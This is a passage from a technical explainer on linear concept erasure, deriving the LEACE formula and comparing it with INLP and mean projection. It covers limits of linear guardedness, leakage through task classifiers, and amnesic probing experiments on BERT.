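$$\mathrm{Cov}(PX + b,\, Z) = P\,\Sigma_{XZ}.$$

The edited vectors are therefore linearly guarded if and only if $P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$, which means that $P$ sends every column of the cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero.

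The minimum number of dimensions an affine eraser must remove is therefore the rank of $\Sigma_{XZ}$. Its columns, $p_i(\mu_i - \mu)$, add up to zero, so the rank is at most $k-1$. Removing one dimension is enough for a binary concept, and removing 17 is enough for 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP removed 360 for the same tags.

Mean projection passes the test, because the cross-covariance of a binary concept is a multiple of $w$, the difference between the group means, and

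$$\left(I - \frac{w w^\top}{w^\top w}\right) w = w - w = 0.$$

Spectral attribute removal eliminates all covariance between the representation and the concept if it removes as many directions as the rank of $\Sigma_{XZ}$, because those directions then span the matrix's columns. *LEACE* calls this version *full-rank SAL*. With fewer directions, some covariance remains and a linear classifier can use it. Shao and colleagues left the number of directions as a setting to choose, but experimented only with binary concepts.

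The test also explains why a single round of INLP failed in the earlier example, $X = (Z + N,\, N)$. Removing the direction $(1,-1)$ changes the cross-covariance from $(1, 0)$ to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which is still not zero.

*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show that the number of rounds depends on the choice of coordinates. In this example, $X_a = (S + aN,\, N)$, where $S$ and $N$ are independent and normally distributed, and the concept is the sign of $S$. Changing $a$ mixes the coordinates differently but loses no information, and removing one direction is always enough to erase the concept. Yet repeatedly removing the least-squares predictor's direction takes one round if $a = 0$ and two for any other $a$.

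INLP can remove many more directions than necessary. In an eight-dimensional example where removing two directions was enough, it stopped after two rounds when the coordinates were at right angles. When the researchers stretched the same data in 200 different ways, it removed all eight dimensions every time. A long run of INLP is therefore not evidence that a network spreads gender over hundreds of dimensions.

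The test only specifies what $P$ must remove, so many matrices pass, including $P = 0$, which erases everything. The LEACE formula gives the one that changes the vectors least.

### Accuracy can stay high

Equal means do not guarantee low accuracy. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and the edited representation is a single number with these values:

| Group | With probability 0.9 | With probability 0.1 | Mean |
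|---|---|---|---|
| A | $+1$ | $-9$ | $0$ |
| B | $-1$ | $+9$ | $0$ |

Groups A and B both have a mean of zero, so the representation is linearly guarded. But a rule that guesses A for positive numbers and B for negative ones is right 90% of the time.

Logistic regression does not find this rule because the rare mistakes are too costly. If it gives the number a weight of $v$, its expected loss is

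$$0.9 \log(1 + e^{-v}) + 0.1 \log(1 + e^{9v}).$$

The average loss is lowest at $v = 0$, where the classifier gives everyone a 50% chance of belonging to each group and the loss is 0.693. With $v = 1$, it classifies 90% of people correctly with a loss of 0.31 each, but it has a loss of 9.0 on each of the others, so the average rises to 1.18. Even a weight of 0.1 raises the average to 0.704.

A threshold's accuracy can be arbitrarily close to 100% even when the two groups have equal means. If group A has the value $1$ with probability $q$ and $-q/(1-q)$ otherwise, and group B is again the mirror image, both means are still zero. A threshold at zero then classifies correctly with probability $q$, which can be arbitrarily close to 1. Equal means rule out only perfect separation, because if all of A lay above a threshold and all of B below it, their means would differ.

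An attacker could find such a threshold with a single-split decision tree, and an employer could apply one without meaning to. If the number in the table were a job applicant's score and the cutoff were zero, 90% of group A would pass but only 10% of group B would, even though the two groups have the same average score.

The same problem affects AUROC, a common measure of how well a score ranks two groups. It is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, with ties counting as half, so random scores give 0.5. In the example, the member of A scores higher only when it has $+1$ and the member of B has $-1$, so the AUROC is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

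When the groups have equal means, the average difference between them is zero, but AUROC does not depend on the size of each difference. Here, A usually scores 2 higher and occasionally 8 or 18 lower, which averages to zero. A fitted logistic regression would not show this because, as He and colleagues note, it gives everyone the same score, so every comparison is a tie and its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

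### What a task classifier can reveal

Erased vectors usually go into another classifier, such as one that predicts a person's profession. Someone who sees only its predictions could try to infer the erased concept, such as gender. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues study when such inference is possible.

If erasure made the representation independent of gender, the predictions would be independent of it too, since processing a vector cannot add information about gender. This argument fails if the representation is guarded only against linear classifiers. The profession classifier picks the category with the highest score, a nonlinear step, so a second classifier that uses its predictions may recover information about gender that no single linear classifier could recover from the representation.

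Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a two-output task classifier cannot leak a binary concept, but their proof covers only simplified predictors. These output one of two fixed probabilities, $\delta$ or $1-\delta$, depending on which side of a linear boundary the vector lies. If these predictors can extract less than $\varepsilon$ of information about the concept from the erased vectors, they can also extract less than $\varepsilon$ from the task classifier's predictions.

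The proof compares the two stages with a single predictor. Because the first predictor outputs only yes or no, the second can only follow that prediction, reverse it or ignore it. Each option is equivalent to applying one simplified predictor directly to the erased vector, with the same boundary, the same boundary with its sides swapped, or no boundary. The second stage therefore cannot extract more information than a single predictor could.

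But equal means do not satisfy the theorem's starting assumption. In the threshold example, placing the boundary at zero can reduce a simplified predictor's loss from 1.20 to 0.33 when $\delta = 0.9$. A task classifier with that boundary would reveal the group 90% of the time, even though the data are linearly guarded.

Another of their results uses accuracy directly. Suppose the two groups are the same size and no linear classifier can identify them with accuracy above $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$. If a task classifier says yes to a share $a$ of group A and a share $b$ of group B, guessing A whenever it says yes is right with probability

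$$\tfrac12 a + \tfrac12 (1 - b) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(a - b).$$

Therefore $a - b$ is at most $2\varepsilon$, and so is $b - a$. Adding the equal difference in the rates of "no" gives the paper's bound of $4\varepsilon$. For example, if no linear classifier exceeds 52% accuracy, the acceptance rates of any linear yes-or-no classifier differ by at most 4 percentage points. This holds even if most nurses are women and most surgeons are men, as long as the groups are balanced overall.

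Classifiers with more than two outputs can leak the concept completely. In the four-cluster example, such a classifier can predict the quadrant using only the weights $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$.

The construction also works in higher dimensions. Suppose several flat boundaries with normal vectors $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m$ divide the space into regions, and all examples within a region share the same value of $Z$. Give each region its own output class, with weights

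$$\sum_{l=1}^{m} s_l\, \theta_l,$$

where $s_l$ is $1$ if the region lies on the positive side of boundary $l$ and $-1$ if it lies on the negative side. For any vector, the class of its own region then has the highest score, because every boundary that separates it from another region adds to its lead. The predicted class identifies the region, and the region identifies $Z$. The raw scores are still linear functions of the vector and have the same average in both groups, so the leak comes from choosing the largest one.

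Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT vectors of biographies after removing gender with R-LACE. They trained classifiers to distinguish between the two professions in each of 15 random pairs, and the predictions revealed little about gender. Two-output classifiers trained to reveal gender extracted more, but less than was available in the original vectors.

They then trained classifiers with up to 64 outputs to reveal as much about gender as possible. Four to eight outputs were enough to recover almost all the information. Combined with the second classifier that infers gender from its predictions, a classifier of this size amounts to a neural network with one hidden layer of four to eight units. An ordinary profession classifier is trained for a different purpose and may leak much less, so the experiment measures what a determined attacker could do.

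### From fitting data to new data

The theorem applies to the group means that the eraser makes equal, which in practice are the means of a finite sample. The true means will usually still differ a little, and a linear classifier can use that difference on new examples.

He and colleagues estimate how much remains. Suppose the representation has $d$ dimensions, rescaled so that within each group it has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Let $w$ be the true difference between the means of two groups. An eraser fitted to $n$ examples, a share $p$ of which have $Z=1$, works with an estimate

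$$\hat{w} = w + \xi,$$

where $\xi$ is sampling error with a variance of about $1/(n\,p(1-p))$ in each coordinate. Let $\hat{P}$ be the projection onto the direction of $\hat{w}$. The eraser removes $\hat{w}$ completely, so the part of $w$ that survives is

$$(I - \hat{P})\,w = -(I - \hat{P})\,\xi .$$

If the original difference is large compared with the sampling error, the squared length of this remainder is about

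$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)} .$$

The remaining difference grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks as the sample grows. Halving it takes four times as many examples, however strongly the representation originally encoded the concept.

For normally distributed groups, the best possible AUROC along this remaining direction is $\Phi\big(\sqrt{(d-1)/(2n\,p(1-p))}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 768 dimensions, this is 0.65 for 10,000 balanced examples and 0.55 for 100,000. A real attacker should do somewhat worse, because it has to estimate the direction from its own data.

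He and colleagues also measured the gap on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling. They used LEACE to erase attributes from the vectors of four image models, then averaged each model's results over 85 pairs, each consisting of a task and an attribute to erase. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Classifier | Tested on | AUROC for the erased attribute |
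|---|---|---|
| Linear | The eraser's fitting data | 0.500 |
| Linear | New people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network | New people | 0.863–0.903 |

Each eraser was fitted to roughly 93,000 photographs. For a sample of that size, the formula gives about 0.55 if the attribute is balanced, which is close to what the linear classifiers achieved. The neural network scored much higher, mainly because of nonlinear information, which fitting the erasers to more photographs would not remove.

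Jin and colleagues explain that the score of exactly 0.500 follows from algebra when the eraser and the classifier use the same sample. Once the sample means are equal, the gradient at zero weights is zero, so training does not move the classifier away from a constant. The score is therefore not evidence that erasure works on new data. They recommend fitting the eraser on one part of the data, training a new classifier on a second and testing it on a third. Related examples, such as frames from the same video, should go into the same part.

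Someone who wants to publish a fixed set of vectors can fit the eraser to that set. The guarantee then applies to exactly those vectors, so every linear score has the same average in both groups across the published set.

Linear erasure sometimes carries over to new data almost perfectly. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes using LEACE to remove a measure of galaxies' spatial extent from a network's internal vectors. Before erasure, a linear probe explained 90% of the variation in this measure among galaxies not used for fitting, while a new probe trained after erasure explained essentially none of it.

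The probes used the average of the vectors that the network computes for each galaxy, and the guarantee covered only this average. The individual vectors still contained enough information to reconstruct the measure. After one more attention step, in which the network combines those vectors, a linear probe could predict the measure almost as well as if nothing had been erased.

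## The LEACE formula: the smallest edit that removes all linear information

Many affine erasers give men and women the same average vector, but some also destroy all the other information in the vectors. LEACE, short for *least-squares concept erasure*, is the affine eraser that makes the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible. It has an exact formula, so fitting it takes a few matrix operations and no training.

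### Stating the problem

An affine eraser $r(x) = Px + b$ linearly guards $Z$ exactly when $P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$. Among all the erasers that meet this condition, LEACE minimises the mean squared change to the representation:

$$\min_{P,\,b} \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert PX + b - X \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0.$$

The constraint does not involve $b$, so $b$ can be settled first. With $\mu = \mathbb{E}[X]$, the mean squared change splits into two parts:

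$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P(X-\mu) - (X-\mu) \rVert^2 \; + \; \lVert P\mu + b - \mu \rVert^2 .$$

The second part is the squared distance that the overall mean moves. It is zero when $b = \mu - P\mu$, which gives $r(x) = \mu + P(x - \mu)$. The best eraser therefore leaves the overall mean unchanged, and only $P$ remains to be chosen.

### Deriving the formula

The coordinates of $X$ usually have different variances and correlate with one another, which makes it hard to see what a given $P$ costs. Whitening removes both complications. Suppose for now that $\Sigma_{XX}$ has an inverse, and let $W = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}$, the symmetric matrix whose square is $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}$. The whitened vector

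$$\tilde{X} = W(X - \mu)$$

has the covariance matrix $W \Sigma_{XX} W = I$, so its coordinates all have variance 1 and no correlations.

The cross-covariance of $\tilde{X}$ with $Z$ is $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. Let $\ell$ be the rank of this matrix. If we rotate the axes of the whitened space so that the first $\ell$ span the matrix's column space, only the first $\ell$ coordinates of $\tilde{X}$ covary with $Z$.

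Each original coordinate, once centred, is a weighted sum of the whitened ones, $X_i - \mu_i = \sum_j c_j \tilde{X}_j$. The eraser replaces it with a different weighted sum, $\sum_j a_j \tilde{X}_j$. Because the whitened coordinates have variance 1 and no correlations, the mean squared difference between the two sums is simply

$$\sum_j (a_j - c_j)^2 .$$

The constraint forces $a_1, \dots, a_\ell$ to be zero, since any other values would leave some covariance with $Z$. It does not restrict the remaining weights, so the best choice is $a_j = c_j$, which adds nothing to the objective. LEACE therefore drops the whitened coordinates that covary with the concept and keeps the rest unchanged.

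Computing the edit takes five steps:

1. Centre the vector by subtracting $\mu$.
2. Whiten it by multiplying by $W$.
3. Project it orthogonally onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, which isolates the part that covaries with $Z$.
4. Undo the whitening.
5. Subtract the result from the original vector.

Together these steps give the LEACE formula,

$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x) = x - W^{+}\, \Pi \, W (x - \mu), \qquad \Pi = (W\Sigma_{XZ})(W\Sigma_{XZ})^{+}.$$

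Here $\Pi$ is the projection in the third step. The superscript $+$ denotes the *pseudoinverse*, which equals the ordinary inverse when a matrix has one and acts as a substitute when it does not.

### The same answer for every inner product

The derivation used Euclidean distance, but some changes to a vector may matter more than others. A symmetric matrix $M$ with no negative eigenvalues defines an inner product, under which the squared length of $x$ is $x^\top M x$. For example, the Mahalanobis distance uses $M = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1}$, which gives more weight to changes in directions where the data vary little.

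A different measure of distance would normally lead to a different best approximation. *LEACE* proves that here it does not. Any such $M$ can be written as $\sum_i m_i u_i u_i^\top$ with perpendicular directions $u_i$ and weights $m_i \ge 0$, so the cost of an eraser is

$$\sum_i m_i \, \mathbb{E}\big[(u_i \cdot r(X) - u_i \cdot X)^2\big].$$

The argument about weighted sums applies to each $u_i \cdot X$ as it does to a single coordinate, and it gives the same $P$ every time. LEACE therefore minimises every term at once, so the weights $m_i$ do not affect the solution.

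This also makes LEACE independent of the choice of coordinates. Stretching and rotating the representation, fitting LEACE there and then reversing the change gives the same eraser as fitting LEACE on the original representation. Mean projection lacks this property, because perpendicular directions may not stay perpendicular after stretching.

### The formula for a binary concept

For a binary concept such as gender, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is a single column $v$. Writing $\Sigma$ for $\Sigma_{XX}$, the projection becomes $\Pi = W v v^\top W / (v^\top W^2 v)$. Substituting $W^2 = \Sigma^{-1}$ gives

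$$P = I - \frac{v\, v^\top \Sigma^{-1}}{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}.$$

Multiplying $v$ by a constant leaves $P$ unchanged, so the difference between the two group means works equally well.

Written as an edit to one vector, this is

$$r(x) = x - \left(\frac{v^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}\right) v .$$

The number in brackets determines how far the vector moves, and $v$ determines the direction. The weights $\Sigma^{-1} v$ inside the brackets are the least-squares regression weights for predicting $Z$ from $X$. LEACE uses these weights to measure how much gender information a vector contains, and removes it along the difference in means. Mean projection uses the difference in means for both purposes, while each round of INLP uses the classifier's weights for both.

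### Why the best projection is oblique

The earlier example $X = (Z + N,\, N)$ shows why it helps to separate the two. Let $Z$ and $N$ each be $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of each other. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This gives $v^\top \Sigma^{-1} = (1, -1)$ and $v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v = 1$, so

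$$P = I - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

LEACE maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_2, x_2)$, while the orthogonal projection that removes $v$ maps it to $(0, x_2)$. The table shows what happens to the four possible points.

| $Z$ | $N$ | Original | Orthogonal projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $1$ | $(2, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
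| $-1$ | $1$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| $1$ | $-1$ | $(0, -1)$ | $(0, -1)$ | $(-1, -1)$ |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | $(-2, -1)$ | $(0, -1)$ | $(-1, -1)$ |

Both erasers make the two values of $Z$ indistinguishable. The orthogonal projection moves two of the points by 2 and leaves the others where they are, so its mean squared change is 2. LEACE moves every point by 1, so its mean squared change is 1.

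The first coordinate is a mixture of $Z$ and $N$. The orthogonal projection sets it to zero, which discards both. LEACE instead replaces it with the best estimate available from the second coordinate, which contains $N$ but nothing about $Z$.

Earlier methods used orthogonal projections because these move each point to the nearest point of a given subspace. But the constraint $P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$ specifies only what the projection must remove, not where the edited points must lie. In the example, both erasers move points horizontally. The orthogonal projection moves them all the way to the vertical axis, while LEACE moves them only to the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$, which is closer to the data on average.

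Moving each point to the *nearest* point on that diagonal would be an even smaller edit, only 0.5, but it would remove the direction $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. The first round of INLP did this in the same example and left information about gender behind.

For any binary concept, the two costs are

$$\text{LEACE: } \; \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}, \qquad\quad \text{orthogonal projection: } \; \frac{v^\top \Sigma\, v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}.$$

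By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean squared change under LEACE is never larger, and the two are equal only if $v$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, as it always is when the data are already white. *MidSteer* (2026), a paper on steering generative models by editing their internal vectors, proves that the common practice of subtracting a vector's component along a concept direction is a special case of LEACE for centred and whitened data.

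A smaller edit does not necessarily preserve more information. In the example, $(0, N)$ and $(N, N)$ both contain only $N$. More generally, if two affine erasers remove the columns of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ and no other directions, an invertible linear map converts one set of edited vectors into the other. A linear classifier trained from scratch without regularisation would therefore do equally well after LEACE or mean projection. LEACE's smaller edit helps systems that stay fixed, such as a classifier trained before erasure or the later layers of a language model, because they were trained on the original coordinates.

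An oblique projection can protect a useful feature that overlaps with the one being removed, but it stretches the representation in some direction. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers a useful feature along a unit direction $u$ and an unwanted one along a unit direction $v$, where $\rho = u \cdot v$ measures how closely they align. Removing $v$ orthogonally reduces the squared length of $u$ to $1 - \rho^2$. A linear map can remove $v$ and keep $u$ intact, but it must stretch some direction by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. At $\rho = 0.9$, the orthogonal projection keeps 19% of the squared length of $u$, while a map that keeps $u$ intact must stretch some direction by a factor of at least about 2.3.

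LEACE minimises only average squared distance, regardless of which features a task needs. According to He and colleagues, a later method called SPLINCE keeps linear guardedness but also preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label.

### Fitting the eraser

The formula needs only $\mu$, $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{XZ}$, which are all built from averages over the $n$ labelled examples:

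$$\Sigma_{XX} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top - \mu\mu^\top, \qquad \Sigma_{XZ} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i z_i^\top - \mu\,\mathbb{E}[Z]^\top .$$

A program can therefore update these statistics one batch at a time, then discard the batch. *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, the documentation for the published code, describes one component that accumulates the statistics and another that applies the eraser. The first needs memory proportional to $d^2$ for a $d$-dimensional representation, and the second needs memory proportional only to $dk$ for $k$ classes. For gender in BERT vectors, the program stores about 590,000 numbers during fitting and a few thousand afterwards.

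The documentation includes a check on 2,048 synthetic examples with 128 dimensions. A logistic regression trained before erasure must have at least one weight larger than 0.1, and one trained on the same examples after erasure must have every weight below 0.0001.

If the representation does not vary in some direction, $\Sigma_{XX}$ has no inverse, so LEACE uses the pseudoinverse. This inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the others at zero, so LEACE does not change the vectors in directions where the data are constant. Any whitening matrix gives the same result, because the choices differ only by a rotation, which the unwhitening step undoes. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026), for example, uses a triangular Cholesky factor in place of the symmetric square root.

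LEACE removes the minimum number of dimensions, at most $k-1$. This is a small loss for gender but can be a large one for a concept with many categories. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes erasing people's identities from vectors that represent recordings of brain activity, with one category per person. If each person has a fixed diagnosis, erasing identity necessarily removes the linear information about the diagnosis too, because once all individuals have the same mean vector, patients and healthy people also have the same mean.

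LEACE can also work with computer-generated labels. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, removed language information from vectors of Swiss legal texts in German, French and Italian, so that a search could match documents by content across languages. They clustered the vectors without language labels, then fitted LEACE using the cluster numbers as labels.

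On one set of texts, the results were the same as with the true labels. This is possible because $\Pi$ depends only on the column space of $\Sigma_{XZ}$, so the numbering of the clusters doesn't matter. On documents from this set that were not used for fitting, a linear probe predicted language with an AUROC of 0.577, and searches found a matching document among the top ten results 96.9% of the time. The method worked less well on texts about US Supreme Court cases from three sources, where the AUROC for predicting the source was 0.699, compared with 0.615 using the true labels.

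### When data are scarce

A covariance matrix for 768 dimensions has almost 300,000 distinct entries, which are hard to estimate accurately from a small sample. Whitening makes the problem worse because it divides by the standard deviation in each direction, so an underestimated variance magnifies noise.

The usual remedy is *shrinkage*, which mixes the sample covariance $S$ with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction. Nora Belrose (2023), in *Use shrinkage for (cross-)covariance estimation*, gives the version that the LEACE code adopted, which simplifies to

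$$\hat{\Sigma} = \alpha S + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)}{d}\, I, \qquad 1 - \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)^2}{n\big(\lVert S \rVert_F^2 - \mathrm{tr}(S)^2/d\big)},$$

where $\lVert S \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $S$. The share of the second matrix, $1-\alpha$, shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows.

Shrinkage does not weaken the guarantee on the fitting data. If any invertible covariance estimate $\hat{\Sigma}$ replaces $\Sigma$ in the binary formula, then

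$$P v = v - v\,\frac{v^\top \hat{\Sigma}^{-1} v}{v^\top \hat{\Sigma}^{-1} v} = 0,$$

so the group means still coincide. A poor estimate of $\Sigma$ only makes the edit larger than necessary. In the extreme case $\hat{\Sigma} = I$, the formula becomes mean projection, so shrinkage moves LEACE some of the way towards it. LEACE then also loses its independence from the choice of coordinates, because, as Jin and colleagues point out, a covariance estimate shrunk towards the identity does not transform consistently when the coordinates change.

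*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* describes a simpler form of regularisation, which adds a thousandth of the average eigenvalue to each diagonal entry of $\Sigma$. The largest covariance left between the erased vectors and the concept was $2 \times 10^{-15}$, which is rounding error.

Errors in $v$ are more serious because they cause the leakage on new data described earlier. Jin and colleagues measured this leakage in vectors from a video model, where the concept was whether a hand was touching an object. They fitted LEACE with a regularised covariance matrix, trained a new probe and tested it, using separate examples for each step. The probe's AUROC was 0.876 when LEACE was fitted on 100 examples, and still 0.647 when it was fitted on 6,000.

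In a synthetic test with 1,024 dimensions, only one coordinate contained the concept, so removing that coordinate would have erased it completely. Mean projection left an AUROC of 0.881 when fitted to 100 examples and 0.572 when fitted to 8,000. Regularising $\Sigma$ cannot correct these errors, because they come from the estimated group means.

### Oracle LEACE

Ordinary LEACE needs concept labels only for fitting. If the true label is also available for every vector to be edited, a smaller edit is possible. EleutherAI, the research group behind the LEACE code, describes this version in a blog post as *oracle LEACE*:

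$$X' = X - \Sigma_{XZ}\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}\,(Z - \mathbb{E}[Z]).$$

Oracle LEACE returns the residual from a least-squares regression that predicts $X$ from $Z$, plus a constant that keeps the overall mean unchanged. When $Z$ is a categorical label, the regression predicts each category's mean, so oracle LEACE subtracts each example's category mean and adds the overall mean. For two groups of equal size whose means differ by $\delta$, it moves every member of one group by $\tfrac12\delta$ and every member of the other by $-\tfrac12\delta$.

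The saving depends on how well $X$ predicts $Z$. Let $R^2$ be the share of the variance in a binary $Z$ that a linear regression on $X$ explains. The two costs are then

$$\text{oracle: } \; \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}, \qquad\quad \text{ordinary: } \; \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{R^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the regression predicts $Z$ perfectly, as in the example with $Z+N$ and $N$, the two edits are identical. If it explains a quarter of the variance in $Z$, the mean squared size of the ordinary edit is four times that of the other.

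However, oracle LEACE can make a concept easier for nonlinear classifiers to predict. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, and the representation is a single number that is 1 for 60% of women and 40% of men and 0 for everyone else. The means differ by 0.2, so the oracle edit subtracts 0.1 from every woman's value and adds 0.1 to every man's. Both groups now have a mean of 0.5, but women have the values $-0.1$ and $0.9$ while men have $0.1$ and $1.1$. A decision tree can identify everyone's gender from the edited number, whereas the best guess from the original was right 60% of the time.

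EleutherAI observed the same problem in preliminary experiments, where neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. It therefore recommends oracle LEACE mainly for studying frozen models, which cannot learn to use these traces. Ordinary LEACE cannot add information about $Z$, because it computes the edited vector from $x$ alone. In the example, it would give everyone the value 0.5, and the mean squared change would be 25 times as large.

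### Continuous concepts

The derivation does not require $Z$ to be a category, so the formula also works when $Z$ is a number, such as age, or a list of numbers. In that case, the guarantee covers only squared error.

LEACE removes at most one dimension of the representation when the concept is a single number, but it can remove all of them when the concept is made of many numbers. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* gives an example in which the concept is a vector produced by a second, "expert" model. The cross-covariance between the two sets of vectors is an invertible matrix, so the only solution to $P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$ is $P = 0$, and LEACE erases the entire representation.

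This happens even though some of the covariances in the example are small, because the constraint requires every covariance to be exactly zero. The edit therefore removes a full dimension for a weak relationship, just as it does for a strong one. Oracle LEACE, which regresses the representation on the expert vector and keeps the residual, would remove only the part that the expert vector predicts, but it requires the expert vector for every new input.

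### The biographies experiment

*LEACE* tests the formula on the Bias in Bios dataset, using vectors from the last layer of a frozen BERT model. It compares LEACE with INLP and R-LACE, which each remove between 1 and 100 directions, and measures the accuracy of a new gender classifier and the mean squared distance between the original and edited vectors. LEACE was the only method to reduce gender accuracy to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about 100 times faster than R-LACE because it needs no gradient-based training.

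Erasure lowered profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the true-positive-rate gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier raised accuracy to 78.1% and the gap to 0.158. With the original classifier, erasure also reduced the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women from 0.867 to 0.392. The high correlation before erasure meant that the classifier tended to recognise women more reliably in professions where they were common.

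Refitting recovered 0.8 of the two lost points of accuracy, so that part of the loss came from applying old weights to edited vectors rather than from missing information. The original classifier had relied partly on the direction that LEACE removed and could not compensate while its weights were frozen. The gap rose again because the refitted classifier could put more weight on other features that help predict professions and still differ between men and women in the same profession.

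Linear guardedness over the whole dataset can even require such differences within professions. Suppose nurses and surgeons were the only professions, and women were more likely than men to be nurses. If a linear score had a higher average for nurses, but the same average for men and women within each profession, its overall average would be higher for women. Erasure makes the overall averages for men and women equal, so any linear score that separates the two professions on average must have different averages for men and women within at least one of them.

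The gap of 0.084 therefore applies only if the profession classifier stays as it was before erasure. An employer who retrained it on the edited vectors should expect a gap closer to 0.158. A version of erasure by He and colleagues addresses this by equalising the group means separately for each value of the task label.

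## Erasing a concept inside a running language model

A language model computes a vector, called a *hidden state*, for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. A probe can show that these vectors contain a concept, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, but not whether the model uses it. To find out, researchers erase the concept from the hidden states, let the model continue, and measure how its predictions change. The main difficulty is that almost any edit makes predictions worse, so a drop in performance may come from the missing concept or from damage to something else.

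### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They removed each property from BERT's last-layer vectors with INLP, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and projects out the direction it uses. BERT then predicted each word from the edited vector. In this experiment, the input included the word to be predicted, so accuracy before the edit was 94%.

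The control removes the same number of random directions. If this harms BERT's performance as much as removing the property does, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the property.

| Property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Majority class | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
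| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A linear probe could predict where phrases start, but erasing this information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure, although six is a small sample.

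As a second control, Elazar and colleagues checked whether INLP had removed more than the labels. They added the true labels back to the edited vectors and retrained the final prediction step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 part-of-speech tags. For dependency labels, which describe the grammatical relations between words, it recovered only to 73.8%, so INLP had removed other information too.

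The random control becomes uninformative when the edit removes nearly everything. When BERT had to predict hidden words, erasing dependency labels took 820 projections, more than the 768 dimensions of the vector. BERT's word accuracy was 4.67% after both this edit and the random one.

Erasure affected some words much more than others. Removing the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy on hidden conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but lowered accuracy on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. This is probably because English has few conjunctions, so knowing that the missing word is a conjunction narrows the choice much more than knowing that it is a noun.

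### Smaller edits give different answers

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with smaller edits. The table shows word accuracy after each edit, with the matching random control in brackets. Accuracy without an edit was 94.1%.

| Eraser | Dependency labels | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
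|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, the random control did more damage than erasure in two of the three cases. With the other methods, erasing the property always did more damage than the control, but the effect was much smaller than the INLP results had suggested. Removing the 45 tags lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points with LEACE and 80 with INLP. Adding the true labels back restored accuracy to almost 97% after LEACE or mean projection, which suggests that these edits had removed little other useful information.

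The choice of eraser can also change which layer appears to matter. *LEACE* compares INLP with LEACE by erasing the 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17, but after INLP a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11.

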